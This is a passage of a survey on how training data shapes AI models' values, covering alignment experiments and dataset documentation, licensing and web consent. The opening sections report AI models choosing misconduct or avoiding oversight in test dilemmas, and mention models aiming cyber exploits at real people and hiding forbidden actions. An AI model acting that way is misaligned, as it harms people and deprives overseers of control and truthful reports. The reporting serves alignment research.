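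| Training data added | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The assistant always did the right thing in both of the 30-million-token datasets. For one of them, the researchers generated the answers with a system prompt about values such as openness and respect for rules, then deleted the prompt before training. These answers were more likely to discuss why the harmful option was wrong, and training on them reduced misconduct much more than training on the other dataset did.

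The advice data looked much less like the test. Its users asked how to handle situations where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, and the assistant only gave advice. In the test, the model itself had to decide what to do and could act through software tools. The advice data still worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size, and it gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training directly on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misalignment on the audits they had held back.

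Most of the advice's effect on misconduct came from the last step in producing it, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely below the rate with no added data. Both versions consist of Claude's ethical advice on the same kind of dilemma, and a brief description could easily fit either one, so the rewriting step is worth recording.

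The researchers also report that training on well-behaved answers reduced misconduct more when the answers followed a system prompt such as "You stop at nothing to achieve your goals." The character explanation would predict this, because behaving well despite such an instruction is stronger evidence of good character. A filter that removed every example with an alarming prompt would delete some of the most useful ones.

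Kutasov and colleagues attribute the gains to the reasons given in the answers. Part of the improvement could also have come from subliminal learning, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice under a special system prompt and was then trained on it, which could have passed on a hidden effect of that prompt. The answers behind the 19% figure came from the same prompt and did little good, which is evidence against this being the main cause. Training on similar advice written by an unrelated model would properly test whether subliminal learning contributed.

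### Does good behaviour usually spread?

*Teaching Claude Why* shows that alignment training can carry over to very different situations, but later reports suggest that this is hard to achieve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), from another team at Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that work on Claude's character often affects its behaviour only in a narrow range of situations. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other systems have recently aimed cyber exploits at real people and computer systems, and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that Tice's documents about good AI behaviour led to much the same scores on realistic chat and agent tests as those about bad AI behaviour.

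These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious data, examples of good conduct in the test situation, generalised poorly. They had applied their better methods to every production Claude model since Opus 4.5, so the problems Lindsey describes probably occurred in some models that had this training. The fall from 22% to about 1% is strong evidence about three fictional scenarios but weaker evidence about how a model will behave in real work. Kutasov and colleagues say their tests can't rule out harmful actions in other situations.

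### From constructed data to ordinary datasets

Researchers built the data in all of these experiments to produce or study a particular effect, and public datasets usually differ from it. In the number experiments, every example came from a teacher prompted to think about one thing all the time. A typical public collection mixes many writers and prompts, which should weaken any single hidden signal, although the studies above did not measure by how much. The main risk is text written by a version of the student's own model that someone has fine-tuned or given a role, because an unmodified model has little to teach an identical copy of itself. A public dataset could well contain such text, especially if a developer used one version of a model to write training data for the next.

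Models are pretrained on a lot of insecure code from the web without becoming broadly malicious. This is probably because the insecure code is mixed in with a much larger amount of ordinary code, and because nobody presents it as an assistant's answer to a trusting user. Fine-tuning datasets lack this protection because every answer in them is an example of how the assistant should behave.

The closest match among the datasets in earlier sections is the harmlessness part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, where many of the preferred answers are harmful. But red-teamers asked for bad behaviour openly, so these answers may suggest an assistant that is too obedient rather than one that deceives its users. Chehbouni and colleagues tested for refusals and toxic text, which can't settle the question. Someone could fine-tune a current model on only the harmful preferred answers and then ask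 it about unrelated subjects, using a model fine-tuned on the acceptable answers from the same dataset as a control.

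## What do datasheets and data cards record, and do they work?

A reader of 10,000 correct coding exercises can't tell which model wrote them or what its system prompt was, although both can affect a model trained on them. The dataset's creators have to record these facts while making it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) offers the best-known plan for doing this.

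### The original datasheet

In electronics, even the simplest component comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru and colleagues propose the same for datasets. Their version has 50 questions in seven groups:

| Group | What the makers describe, for example |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they created the dataset, and who paid for it |
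| Composition | What each item is, how many there are, and any known errors |
| Collection process | Who gathered the data, what they earned, and whether the people in it consented |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What the makers changed or removed, and whether they kept the raw data |
| Uses | Which tasks the dataset suits, and which it does not |
| Distribution | Who can obtain it, and under what licence |
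| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and what happens to older versions |

The question about raw data, for example, covers material such as the written critiques that exposed the scoring fault in UltraFeedback.

A datasheet serves two main groups. It helps people who might use the dataset decide whether it suits their purpose, and answering its questions prompts the dataset's makers to think about their assumptions and about possible harms. Gebru and colleagues want makers to read most of the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans. They oppose automating the process because, although it would save time, makers would no longer have to think through their answers.

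The team revised the questions over about two years, partly by trying them with product teams at two large American technology companies. The product teams were more likely to answer legal and ethical questions spread through the form than those grouped in a separate section. After advice from lawyers, the team also replaced questions about legal compliance with factual ones, so that dataset makers would not have to give legal opinions.

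Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet can't prevent every problem. Dataset creators can't foresee every use, and finding a bias often requires demographic information that they don't have. The datasheet questions also predate the large-scale use of models to write training data. A creator could mention GPT-3.5 when describing how the data was collected, but none of the questions cover a model's exact version or system prompt.

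### Data statements, nutrition labels and data cards

Other formats are narrower or go deeper on one subject. Data statements, which Bender and Friedman proposed in 2018 for language data, describe the people who produced the text, the variety of language they used, and the people who annotated the text. A data statement would specify whose English a corpus contains, where a datasheet might list it only as English. A data statement for C4 would have drawn attention to how little African American English the corpus contains.

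Dataset nutrition labels are inspired by food labels, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Their designers have since adopted some of the datasheet questions.

A data card is a lighter version of a datasheet. Google published an early one with Open Images, a collection of photographs. Most developers now see data cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, where the card appears on the dataset's page. The site's template suggests five sections: a description of the dataset, the structure of its files, how its makers created it, considerations for using it, and additional information such as the licence.

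### Croissant, a format for machines

All of these records are mainly prose, so a program can't easily compare a thousand of them. The Croissant standard stores the same kinds of information in named fields. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 fields in version 1.1. Ten are core fields, such as the dataset's name, creator, language and licence. The other 20 belong to Croissant's responsible-AI extension, which includes how people collected and annotated the data, its known limitations and its intended uses.

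A search tool can use the core fields to find every French dataset with an open licence. But many of the responsible-AI fields contain whole paragraphs, so a program can locate the paragraph on limitations but still has to interpret it. Even a short field can be ambiguous. When annotators checked entries for a dataset's publisher, they agreed slightly less often than chance would predict, because some took the publisher to be the website hosting the data, some the conference, and others the makers' institution.

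Hugging Face and other large platforms support Croissant, and they can fill in some fields automatically by examining the files. Only the makers can supply most of the rest. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring the format for new datasets in 2025 and added the responsible-AI fields in 2026. (The next section covers laws that require disclosure.)

Many dataset makers haven't published the information needed to fill in these fields. Across 602 papers about datasets, Arda and colleagues found answers for 64% of the fields. More than 90% of papers discussed limitations and intended uses, but fewer than 25% gave the data collection period. A model produced the figures for 500 of the papers, and no person checked them.

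### A datasheet for the Helpful and Harmless data

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset is a good test of the format, because earlier sections have described what it contains and how models trained on it behave. The paper that introduced it, by Bai and colleagues, answers many datasheet questions, although it doesn't use the format:

| Question | Answer from the paper |
|---|---|
| Why did the makers create it? | To test training techniques |
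| Who wrote the answers? | Almost entirely Anthropic's own models with 52 billion parameters, in several versions |
| Who chose between them? | American workers on Mechanical Turk, who supplied about 80% of the data, and freelancers from the website Upwork |
| What did they earn? | Anthropic aimed for well above California's minimum wage |
| What did the makers remove? | Comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference |
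| Are there known errors? | Researchers and workers agreed on only about 63% of the labels they compared |
| What should others avoid? | Collecting harmlessness data by having workers pick the worse answer |

Several of these answers would help a developer who is considering using the data. For example, they show that a model trained on it would learn what a small and fairly similar group of workers liked. Early in the project, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the comparisons, and Anthropic built a group of regular workers from those whose conversations it judged best. Of 28 regular workers surveyed, none was 55 or over, one was Black, and 20 had a degree.

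The two parts of the dataset also differ in the age of the models that wrote the answers. Of about 44,000 red-teaming comparisons, 42,000 used answers from the earliest version of the assistant, while later versions supplied 74,000 of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons. The earliest version was also the weakest, which may be one reason why Chehbouni and colleagues found so many unhelpful answers in the harmlessness part.

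Discarding the weakest preferences also removes many close calls, so the remaining labels make people look more decisive than they were. The workers recorded how strongly they preferred an answer, but Bai and colleagues gave every remaining comparison equal weight.

The meaning of the labels may also have shifted. Partway through the project, Anthropic sent its regular workers a message suggesting that they treat confident factual errors as harmful. A worker who followed this advice could label the same pair differently before and after the message. Collection dates would help users check for such a change, but dates are among the facts that dataset papers most often omit.

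A datasheet entry can describe the labeling instructions accurately and still mislead readers about the labels. Bai and colleagues told workers to reward honest answers and to be suspicious of any web link, because the assistant often invented them. Based on those instructions, a datasheet could record that workers chose the more helpful and honest answer. But Bai and colleagues report that workers often preferred answers with links that didn't work.

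The warning about red-teaming has had limited influence. Bai and colleagues believe the red-teaming task made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to have workers choose the better answer. Many later developers took a riskier step that Bai and colleagues had skipped, first training the model to imitate the preferred answers. Part of the warning is in a footnote to a long paper, so someone who only downloads the files is unlikely to see it.

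Chehbouni and colleagues judged nearly 44% of the supposedly harmless answers to be harmful, which the table does not show. The dataset's makers could have reported such a figure only if they had counted the harmful answers, and the datasheet question about errors might have prompted them to do so.

### How fully do makers complete their cards?

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Of these, 42% had no card, 27% had an empty one and 31% had a card with some text. Datasets with some text in their cards accounted for 95% of downloads.

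The most popular datasets had the fullest cards. Among cards with text, 86% of those for the 100 most downloaded datasets had all five suggested sections filled in, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets that nobody had downloaded. The study can't show whether good cards attract users, because popular datasets may have more careful makers, or more volunteers who improve the card later.

A complete card can still omit what a developer most needs to know. In the 100 most popular cards, the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up 2.1% of the text, while descriptions of the dataset and its file structure made up 70%. Software identified the sections by their titles and checked only that they weren't empty, so a vague sentence counted as much as a measurement. One card warns that the dataset might contain the social biases of its time, which is probably true but gives a developer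 nothing to test.

These figures are now old. According to Arda and colleagues, Hugging Face has more than 500,000 public datasets, about 20 times as many as in the study. It gained over 32,000 a month in 2025, and nobody has shown that the new ones are as well documented as the top 100 were.

### Do datasheets change what engineers do?

A card helps only if someone reads it and acts on it. Boyd (2020) pointed out in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* that researchers did not yet know how engineers would adopt and use such tools. The following year, Boyd published an article on this question and used its conclusion as the title: *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*.

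That is encouraging, but an engineer who notices a problem may still use the dataset because there is no better one or no time to look for one. To show that datasheets affect the values models learn, researchers would have to give datasheets to some developers and not others, then test the models each group trained. None of the studies in this section did this.

Good datasheets contain information that engineers could act on. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) read ten datasheets and ten model cards, which are similar documents about models, looking for statements that a software team could turn into a requirement, such as an intended use or a known limitation. They found many, but also repetition and uneven detail. They deliberately looked for high-quality examples, in papers that cited the original proposals, so typical documents are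 probably less useful.

### One description, many languages

A single record for a large collection can also hide differences within it. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (August 2026), Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru checked 20 safety datasets one language at a time. They chose Hausa, Swahili and French to represent languages with few, moderate and plentiful resources. This gave them 25 slices, each covering one language in one dataset. For each slice, they filled in a 31-field form based partly on the datasheet questions, and compared the makers' descriptions with the paper's methods and the released files.

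One of the most carefully documented collections was XTREMESPEECH, which covers hateful and dangerous speech in several countries. It used local fact-checkers as annotators and included a full data statement. But annotator agreement on the Kenyan portion had a kappa of only 0.13, the lowest in the audit.

The formula for kappa, which Chehbouni and colleagues also used, is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

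If two annotators would assign the same category 40% of the time by chance, and they actually agree on 48% of passages, kappa is (0.48 − 0.40) / 0.60, or 0.13. That is only 13% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The 63% agreement in Anthropic's data also looks weaker by this measure. With two answers to choose from, chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa is about 0.26.

XTREMESPEECH reports and discusses the Kenyan figure, but a developer who reads only the description of the whole collection could easily miss it. Onuoha and colleagues think the categories caused the low agreement. Annotators had to decide whether a passage was derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous, on a scale designed for comparing countries, and Kenyans may distinguish those categories differently. This is plausible, but difficult passages or careless work could also produce a low kappa.

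Most dataset makers reported even less. Only six of the 25 slices had a published figure for annotator agreement in their own language. These figures can differ a lot within one dataset. In AfriHate, a collection of hateful and abusive posts, agreement was 0.75 in Hausa and 0.55 in Swahili.

The audit found other mismatches between datasets and their descriptions. The TukaBench paper describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the public release has 300. The NaijaOffens web page lists 17,150 labelled tweets in a folder that does not exist. This dataset is listed as dropped in the audit but is still counted among the 25 slices. A Swahili hate-speech dataset with 101,014 items combines three earlier collections, so a developer who adds it to those collections gains new labels but little new text.

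UbuntuGuard allows a more controlled comparison because it used the same steps to translate safety policies into Hausa and Swahili, and one native speaker checked 20 pairs in each language. Despite this equal effort, Swahili scored 93.30 on the paper's own measure of translation quality, while Hausa scored 66.37, below the paper's pass mark of 70. UbuntuGuard still released the Hausa policies, as part of a collection presented as covering ten African languages.

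Onuoha and colleagues connect these gaps with studies in which long conversations still trick models into giving harmful answers in African languages. The two may be related, but the audit examines data and records, not models. Testing this would require training the same model on better Hausa data and checking whether it became harder to trick. The audit also covers only three languages, and one person rated each slice, although the team reviewed doubtful cases together.

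### The case for scores

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha et al., 2025) argues that a maker can answer every datasheet question honestly and still have poor data, and that readers have no agreed way to judge the answers. Conference checklists have a similar weakness, because a "yes" or "no" can't describe a dataset that people and a model annotated together. Reviewers with little time may judge a dataset by its size or number of languages instead.

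Their alternative, DataRubrics, rates a dataset on ten aspects of quality, including where the data came from, who annotated it, and how the makers checked it. Its criteria distinguish human-written from machine-written data. The team applied the criteria by hand to 100 NeurIPS papers, then had a language model use them to assess papers from a range of conferences.

Winata and colleagues' criticism of datasheets is partly unfair. When they compare formats, they credit datasheets with covering how a dataset was created and what it is useful for, but not its sources or annotation. Yet Gebru and colleagues include questions about how the makers acquired the data, who was involved and whether anyone validated it. Winata and colleagues seem to have judged an early draft, because they list a section on legal and ethical considerations that Gebru's team removed during development, and omit the section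 on uses that the team added.

Open-ended answers about a dataset are hard to compare, so *TEDI* (2025) breaks documentation into 143 questions whose answers anyone can verify. It analyzed more than 100 datasets that combine media, such as text and images, and concluded that many popular ones fall short of minimum ethical standards.

But a score based on a dataset's paper measures what the makers wrote about the data. The paper on the Helpful and Harmless data describes the annotators, their pay and their poor agreement with researchers in unusual detail, so it could score well on several of these criteria. A reviewer would still have to sample the data itself to learn what share of the preferred answers are harmful.

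### Can a model write the datasheet?

Tens of thousands of new datasets appear each month, which makes automated documentation appealing. Arda and colleagues tested how well 24 systems could fill in Croissant's 30 fields from a dataset's paper. The final test used 88 of the 102 papers for which people had checked the correct entries. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper at once, scored 0.709 out of 1, with partial credit for incomplete answers.

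Claude left only 2.4% of the responsible-AI fields empty when the paper had an answer, while systems that split the work into several steps missed 11% to 15%. In drafts by an earlier Claude model, the most common faults were incomplete answers and facts in the wrong field, and invented facts made up about 10% of errors. These results suggest that a model can already produce a useful draft when the dataset's makers have written a thorough paper, but scores fell steadily as papers became less informative.

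Models are more likely to make things up when they have less to read. In *Less Is More?*, published in June 2026, Gan, Das and colleagues had four small open models describe 252 public datasets about London. The models saw only a dataset's title, its title and column headings, or its title, headings and some sample rows. Another model rated the descriptions from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as clarity and provenance.

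Adding the column headings lowered every model's average score by 0.07 to 0.22 points. Sample rows recovered some of the loss, but all four models still scored highest with only the title. Given the title "Financial Capability and Child Poverty", for example, a Llama model wrote a fluent account of the dataset's purpose and made up its variables and sources. The rating model did not have to verify such details, so it may have rated confident inventions above dry but accurate lists of columns, much as Anthropic's workers favoured answers with dead links.

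The decline in provenance was clearest in the Qwen model's descriptions, where its share of the content fell from 12% when the model had only the title to 1% when it had all the information. The Mistral model's descriptions never mentioned provenance. This isn't surprising, because a table's columns seldom show who collected the data or why. The rating model preferred the generated descriptions to the publishers' own in 73% to 93% of cases, but Gan and colleagues warn that this may only reflect a bias toward text that resembles a model's writing.

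Neither study tested the original objection, that makers should think about the questions while they can still change the dataset. By the time a model reads the finished paper, it is too late for that. Bai and colleagues, for example, could only plan to fix their red-teaming task in future work. Answering the question about how collection methods might affect later uses could have alerted them to the problem before the first worker started.

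Winata and colleagues reply that the number of new datasets has made some automation necessary, at least to guide reviewers. The objection is also weaker for old datasets, whose makers may have moved to other work. Gebru and colleagues themselves wrote a datasheet for a collection of film reviews that others had made, and answered some questions with "unknown".

For new datasets, Arda and colleagues suggest a common compromise in which a model writes a draft and the makers correct it, but their own data gives a reason for caution. The people who checked entries for the benchmark started from a model's drafts. When the team repeated the exercise on ten papers with drafts from a different model, the results favoured whichever model had written the drafts. People may think less hard when correcting a plausible answer than when filling in a blank space.

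Software could avoid this by filling in only routine facts, such as the licence and number of items, and turning the other fields into questions for the dataset's makers. Researchers could test the idea by giving some teams a blank datasheet, some a model's draft and some only the unanswered questions, all before data collection, then counting how many teams in each group changed their plans.

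## Can records show whether people agreed to the use of their data?

An auditor can check most of the properties in a datasheet against the data, but can rarely check consent this way. Anyone with the files can count words, look for slurs or judge whether an answer is harmful. A blog post reads the same whether its writer offered it for training, objected or never thought about it.

Several parties may also have a say over one item. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, distinguish the person an image shows, the copyright owner, the person who uploaded it and the company that runs the website. They describe a photograph of a couple with a caption that names a high school student at a queer event. It came from a news article for which the student had given an interview and submitted the picture. The student presumably agreed to appear in the article, but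 that doesn't mean they agreed to have the picture used to train a model.

Some objections show up in the content. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned image links. They estimate that about 122 million of its English items carry a copyright notice. They also checked 955 random images by hand and found watermarks on 106 (11%). The best of the four detectors they tried found only 59% of these watermarks, and about half of the images it flagged had no watermark. A copyright notice claims ownership without mentioning AI, and its absence doesn't mean permission, because American copyright applies automatically. To learn more, an auditor needs a record of where the item came from and on what terms.

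### Missing and mistaken licences

A licence sets out what other people may do with a work. For *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Mahari, Chen and colleagues traced the licences of 1,858 datasets in 44 popular fine-tuning collections, including Alpaca and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. They searched for the licence that each dataset's creators had chosen and compared it with the entries on the hosting sites GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. Each site listed no licence for about 70% of the datasets. The researchers' own search reduced that share to about 31%.

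The table shows what they found for the datasets that Hugging Face listed as open to commercial use, and for those it listed without a licence:

| The auditors' finding | Listed as commercial | Listed without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 176 | 677 |
| No licence found | 164 | 395 |
| Non-commercial or academic use only | 122 | 217 |
| Total | 462 | 1,289 |

The auditors confirmed only 38% of the commercial labels. Another 26% were on datasets whose creators had ruled out commercial use. Contributors often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. More than half of the datasets without a licence label allowed commercial use, so a cautious developer would have avoided them unnecessarily.

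The number of restricted datasets depends partly on a legal judgement. OpenAI's terms of use forbid using its models' output to build competing models, and the audit treats those terms as a non-commercial licence. Mahari and colleagues acknowledge that people who merely downloaded the output may not be bound by them.

A correct licence can also cover less than it seems to. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Common Pile v0.1* that the licence on large web corpora such as FineWeb and Dolma applies to the collection, while the writers keep the copyright in each document. Hong and colleagues report that CommonPool's licence likewise covers only the table of links and captions, not the images, and that it allows commercial use even though the dataset's makers intended it for research.

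Another problem is licence laundering, in which someone republishes a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give. Kandpal and colleagues left out several large collections, including one of YouTube transcripts, because they could not be confident that the copyright owners had supplied the licences. So a developer who finds an open licence on a dataset's page still needs to know who attached it.

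### How fast websites withdrew permission

Most web pages have no licence, so the nearest thing to a record of permission is usually robots.txt, a file listing the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) that a site's owner wants to keep out. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited about 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. It used archived copies of each site's rules from January 2016 to April 2024, and counted text as restricted if its site fully blocked at least one crawler belonging to an AI developer or web archive.

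In mid-2023, about 1% of the three corpora came from restricted sites. By April 2024, the share had reached 5% to 7%. Among the sites that had supplied the most text, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google introduced AI crawlers that websites could block by name.

These sites changed their rules after the datasets' makers collected the text. C4, for example, contains pages from April 2019. A corpus can therefore follow every site's rules on the day of collection and conflict with many sites' rules five years later. Longpre and colleagues also do not treat the earlier lack of restrictions as consent, since few site owners in 2019 were probably thinking about chatbots.

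About 45% of the text in C4 came from sites whose terms of service now restrict crawling or the use of their data for AI. Many of these sites had no matching rule in robots.txt, while other sites blocked crawlers there without mentioning them in their terms. Some robots.txt files also contained mistakes. On 4.5% of websites, the file blocked crawler names that Anthropic says it does not own, but not Anthropic's actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

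Websites have continued to add restrictions. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, report that 25.2% of the thousand most visited websites and 10.6% of the top million restricted OpenAI's training crawler in September 2025.

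Refusal is much rarer on the web as a whole. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports an October 2026 crawl of about 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. One headline could therefore say that half the web has refused AI and another that hardly anyone has, and both could be based on accurate figures about different kinds of site.

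These rules depend on voluntary compliance. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed them. But *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stronger system, describes an August 2025 report by Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages. Cloudflare found that the AI search company Perplexity had used undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that blocked its declared one. A robots.txt file records a site's request, but someone would need the crawler's logs to learn whether its operator complied.

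### Whose decision does an opt-out record?

Many site owners don't write these rules themselves. Shoptet, an online shopping platform, supplies the robots.txt file for the shops it hosts. Archived copies show that a line disallowing AI training appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between August and September 2026, which suggests a single update by the platform. Shop owners can change the setting, but about 60% of Czech shops on the platform had the line in October.

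This default produced 78% of all opt-outs on Lawenda's Czech list. Without it, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, close to Germany's. When a company instead left site owners to switch on the opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% of its sites used it. Lawenda calls this delegated consent, because a platform gives or withholds permission on behalf of thousands of people who may not know about the setting.

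The distinction has legal consequences in the European Union. EU copyright law lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect those opt-outs. It is still legally unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the rights holder's decision.

Audits that start from Common Crawl also miss some of the clearest refusals. Lawenda compared the Slovak sites in Common Crawl's records with a random sample from the national registry. Of the sampled sites, 2.9% of those in the records opted out, compared with 4.8% of those not in them. The difference comes from sites that block Common Crawl's crawler and so seldom enter its records. The audit by Longpre and colleagues probably has the same bias, since all three of its corpora came from Common Crawl.

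### Illegal images and personal documents

A permission record can't make every item acceptable. LAION-5B is a collection of about five billion image links and captions that developers used in training Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen. According to Hong and colleagues, LAION took it down in December 2023, after a researcher named Thiel found child sexual abuse material among the linked images. In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, which leaves out the links to the detected material. This didn't change the copies people had already downloaded or the models they had trained on them.

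Personal information is harder to deal with, because much of it is legal to publish and someone may have uploaded it willingly. Hong and colleagues searched a random 0.1% of CommonPool, about 12.8 million items, using software to flag possible cases and people to check them. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences, social security numbers and children's birth certificates. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and condition.

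The team studied CVs and cover letters in more detail. A keyword search found 3,770 candidate images, and 3,634 could still be downloaded. People judged 805 of these to be legible documents that were not obviously fake, and matched 168 to a real person with a public profile or news coverage. Multiplying by 1,000 gives about 168,000 such documents in the whole dataset, with an error range of 136,000 to 200,000. The estimate is cautious because it leaves out people without a public profile and documents that the search missed.

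Some of the CVs gave a home address, religion, disability or criminal record. Others included the contact details of referees or the birth dates of the applicant's children, who had no say in the upload. The researchers found archived records showing when 70 of the 168 images were online, and most of the dates were before 2022. These people wanted a job and could hardly have considered whether their CV would train an image generator.

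CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by blurring faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that the blurring software missed at least 100 million faces. Anyone downloading the images can also turn the blurring off. CommonPool's datasheet accurately listed sensitive data as "highly likely", but such a general warning doesn't help people find out whether the dataset includes their own CV. People have downloaded DataComp's datasets more than two million times.

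People who do find themselves in the dataset also have difficulty getting out of it. When someone discovered their medical records through LAION-5B and asked for them to be removed, one of its developers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the CommonPool sample no longer worked, and in about a fifth of those cases the website had refused access. The captions for these images, including any names, remain in the dataset.

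Legal protection for the same document also varies by place. EU data protection law covers personal information even when it is public, while California's privacy law exempts much of the information that people have made public themselves. To work out which rules apply, a developer would need to know where the person lives and who uploaded the CV, but the dataset doesn't record either.

### Does consent affect what models value?

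A text is the same whether or not its writer agreed to its use. If two developers train identical models on identical files, the models will learn the same things even if only one of the developers asked the writers for permission. Consent can affect learned values only indirectly, by changing which text developers use.

The pattern of refusals gives some reason to expect an effect, because a developer who respects them will lose far more reliable news than unreliable news. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses accuracy and political leaning. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. The share was 58.0% for politically neutral outlets, 19.6% for left-leaning ones and 4.1% for right-leaning ones. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues similarly found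 that 60.0% of reputable news sites blocked AI crawlers, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

It is less clear how much this has changed actual corpora. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that the share of FineWeb's text from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. In their discussion section, they give much larger increases for a different period and don't explain the difference. They don't claim that blocking caused the rise, and other changes in the web or in Common Crawl could have contributed.

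The closest experiment is in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), by Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues. They took FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every page whose site blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the tokens by 8%. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full collection and one from the reduced version. On ten general tests, the model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5% and the one trained on the reduced version averaged 42.8%. A third model, trained without pages from 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6%.

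The second model did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on questions written to mislead. In separate tests, leaving out medical publishers also reduced medical knowledge. But Fan and colleagues measured knowledge and reasoning, not stances or choices between actions. No published experiment seems to directly measure how withdrawn consent affects a model's values.

Their data does suggest one reason why the effect might be small. Removing sites that had opted out reduced the share of news and science pages and increased the share of personal blogs, but the overall mix of topics changed little. Much of the removed text also survived elsewhere. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents contained a 50-token passage that matched a page from the *New York Times*, which had opted out. In the reduced version the figure was still 0.267%, often because another site had republished the article.

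But a small change in the data could still change a model's values a lot. In Tice's experiments, documents making up about 1% of the training tokens greatly changed how models answered questions about AI. Those documents were written to change those answers, whereas blocking removes text on many subjects. Researchers could test the effect of blocking by giving Fan's models the same fine-tuning and asking them Bhatia's contested questions, using several copies of each model to rule out chance.

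### What openly licensed text contains

A developer can go further and use only text whose owners have allowed anyone to reuse it. The Common Pile holds eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under licences that permit any use. Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters on it, and they performed about as well as Llama 1 and 2 models trained on unlicensed text with similar computing budgets.

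Its contents differ a great deal from those of an ordinary web corpus. They include research papers, computer code, patents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, Wikipedia and books published before 1929. They also include transcripts of more than 1.1 million YouTube videos and two decades of chat about the Ubuntu operating system. Ordinary web pages play a small part because few have an open licence. To find those that do, the team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything.

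These sources could easily shape a model's values. Old books reflect the attitudes of their time to women and empire, and officials and judges write about crime or immigration differently from the people affected. However, the Common Pile leaves out text written by other models, because nobody has settled whether a developer can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. That removes one way for a closed model's tendencies to spread. These effects are guesses based on the dataset's contents until someone compares the stances of models trained on the Common Pile with those of similar models trained on web text.

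An open licence is better evidence of permission than silence, but it isn't quite agreement to AI training. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that someone who chose such a licence may not have had language models in mind. People who wrote books published before 1929 did not have them in mind, and people described in court decisions never chose a licence.

Developers can also keep using ordinary web text but apply sites' current refusals to pages collected earlier. *Apertus* removed pages from FineWeb and its multilingual successor if the site had since blocked common AI crawlers. English lost more text than other languages did, so honoring these refusals also slightly changes whose writing a model learns from.

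### What the law makes developers reveal

None of these audits can examine private training data, so two recent laws require developers to describe it. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary, published in July 2025, covers the main public datasets, the types of private and synthetic data, and the steps taken to respect copyright opt-outs. It also includes the domains that supplied the most content to developers' own web crawls, usually the top 10%.

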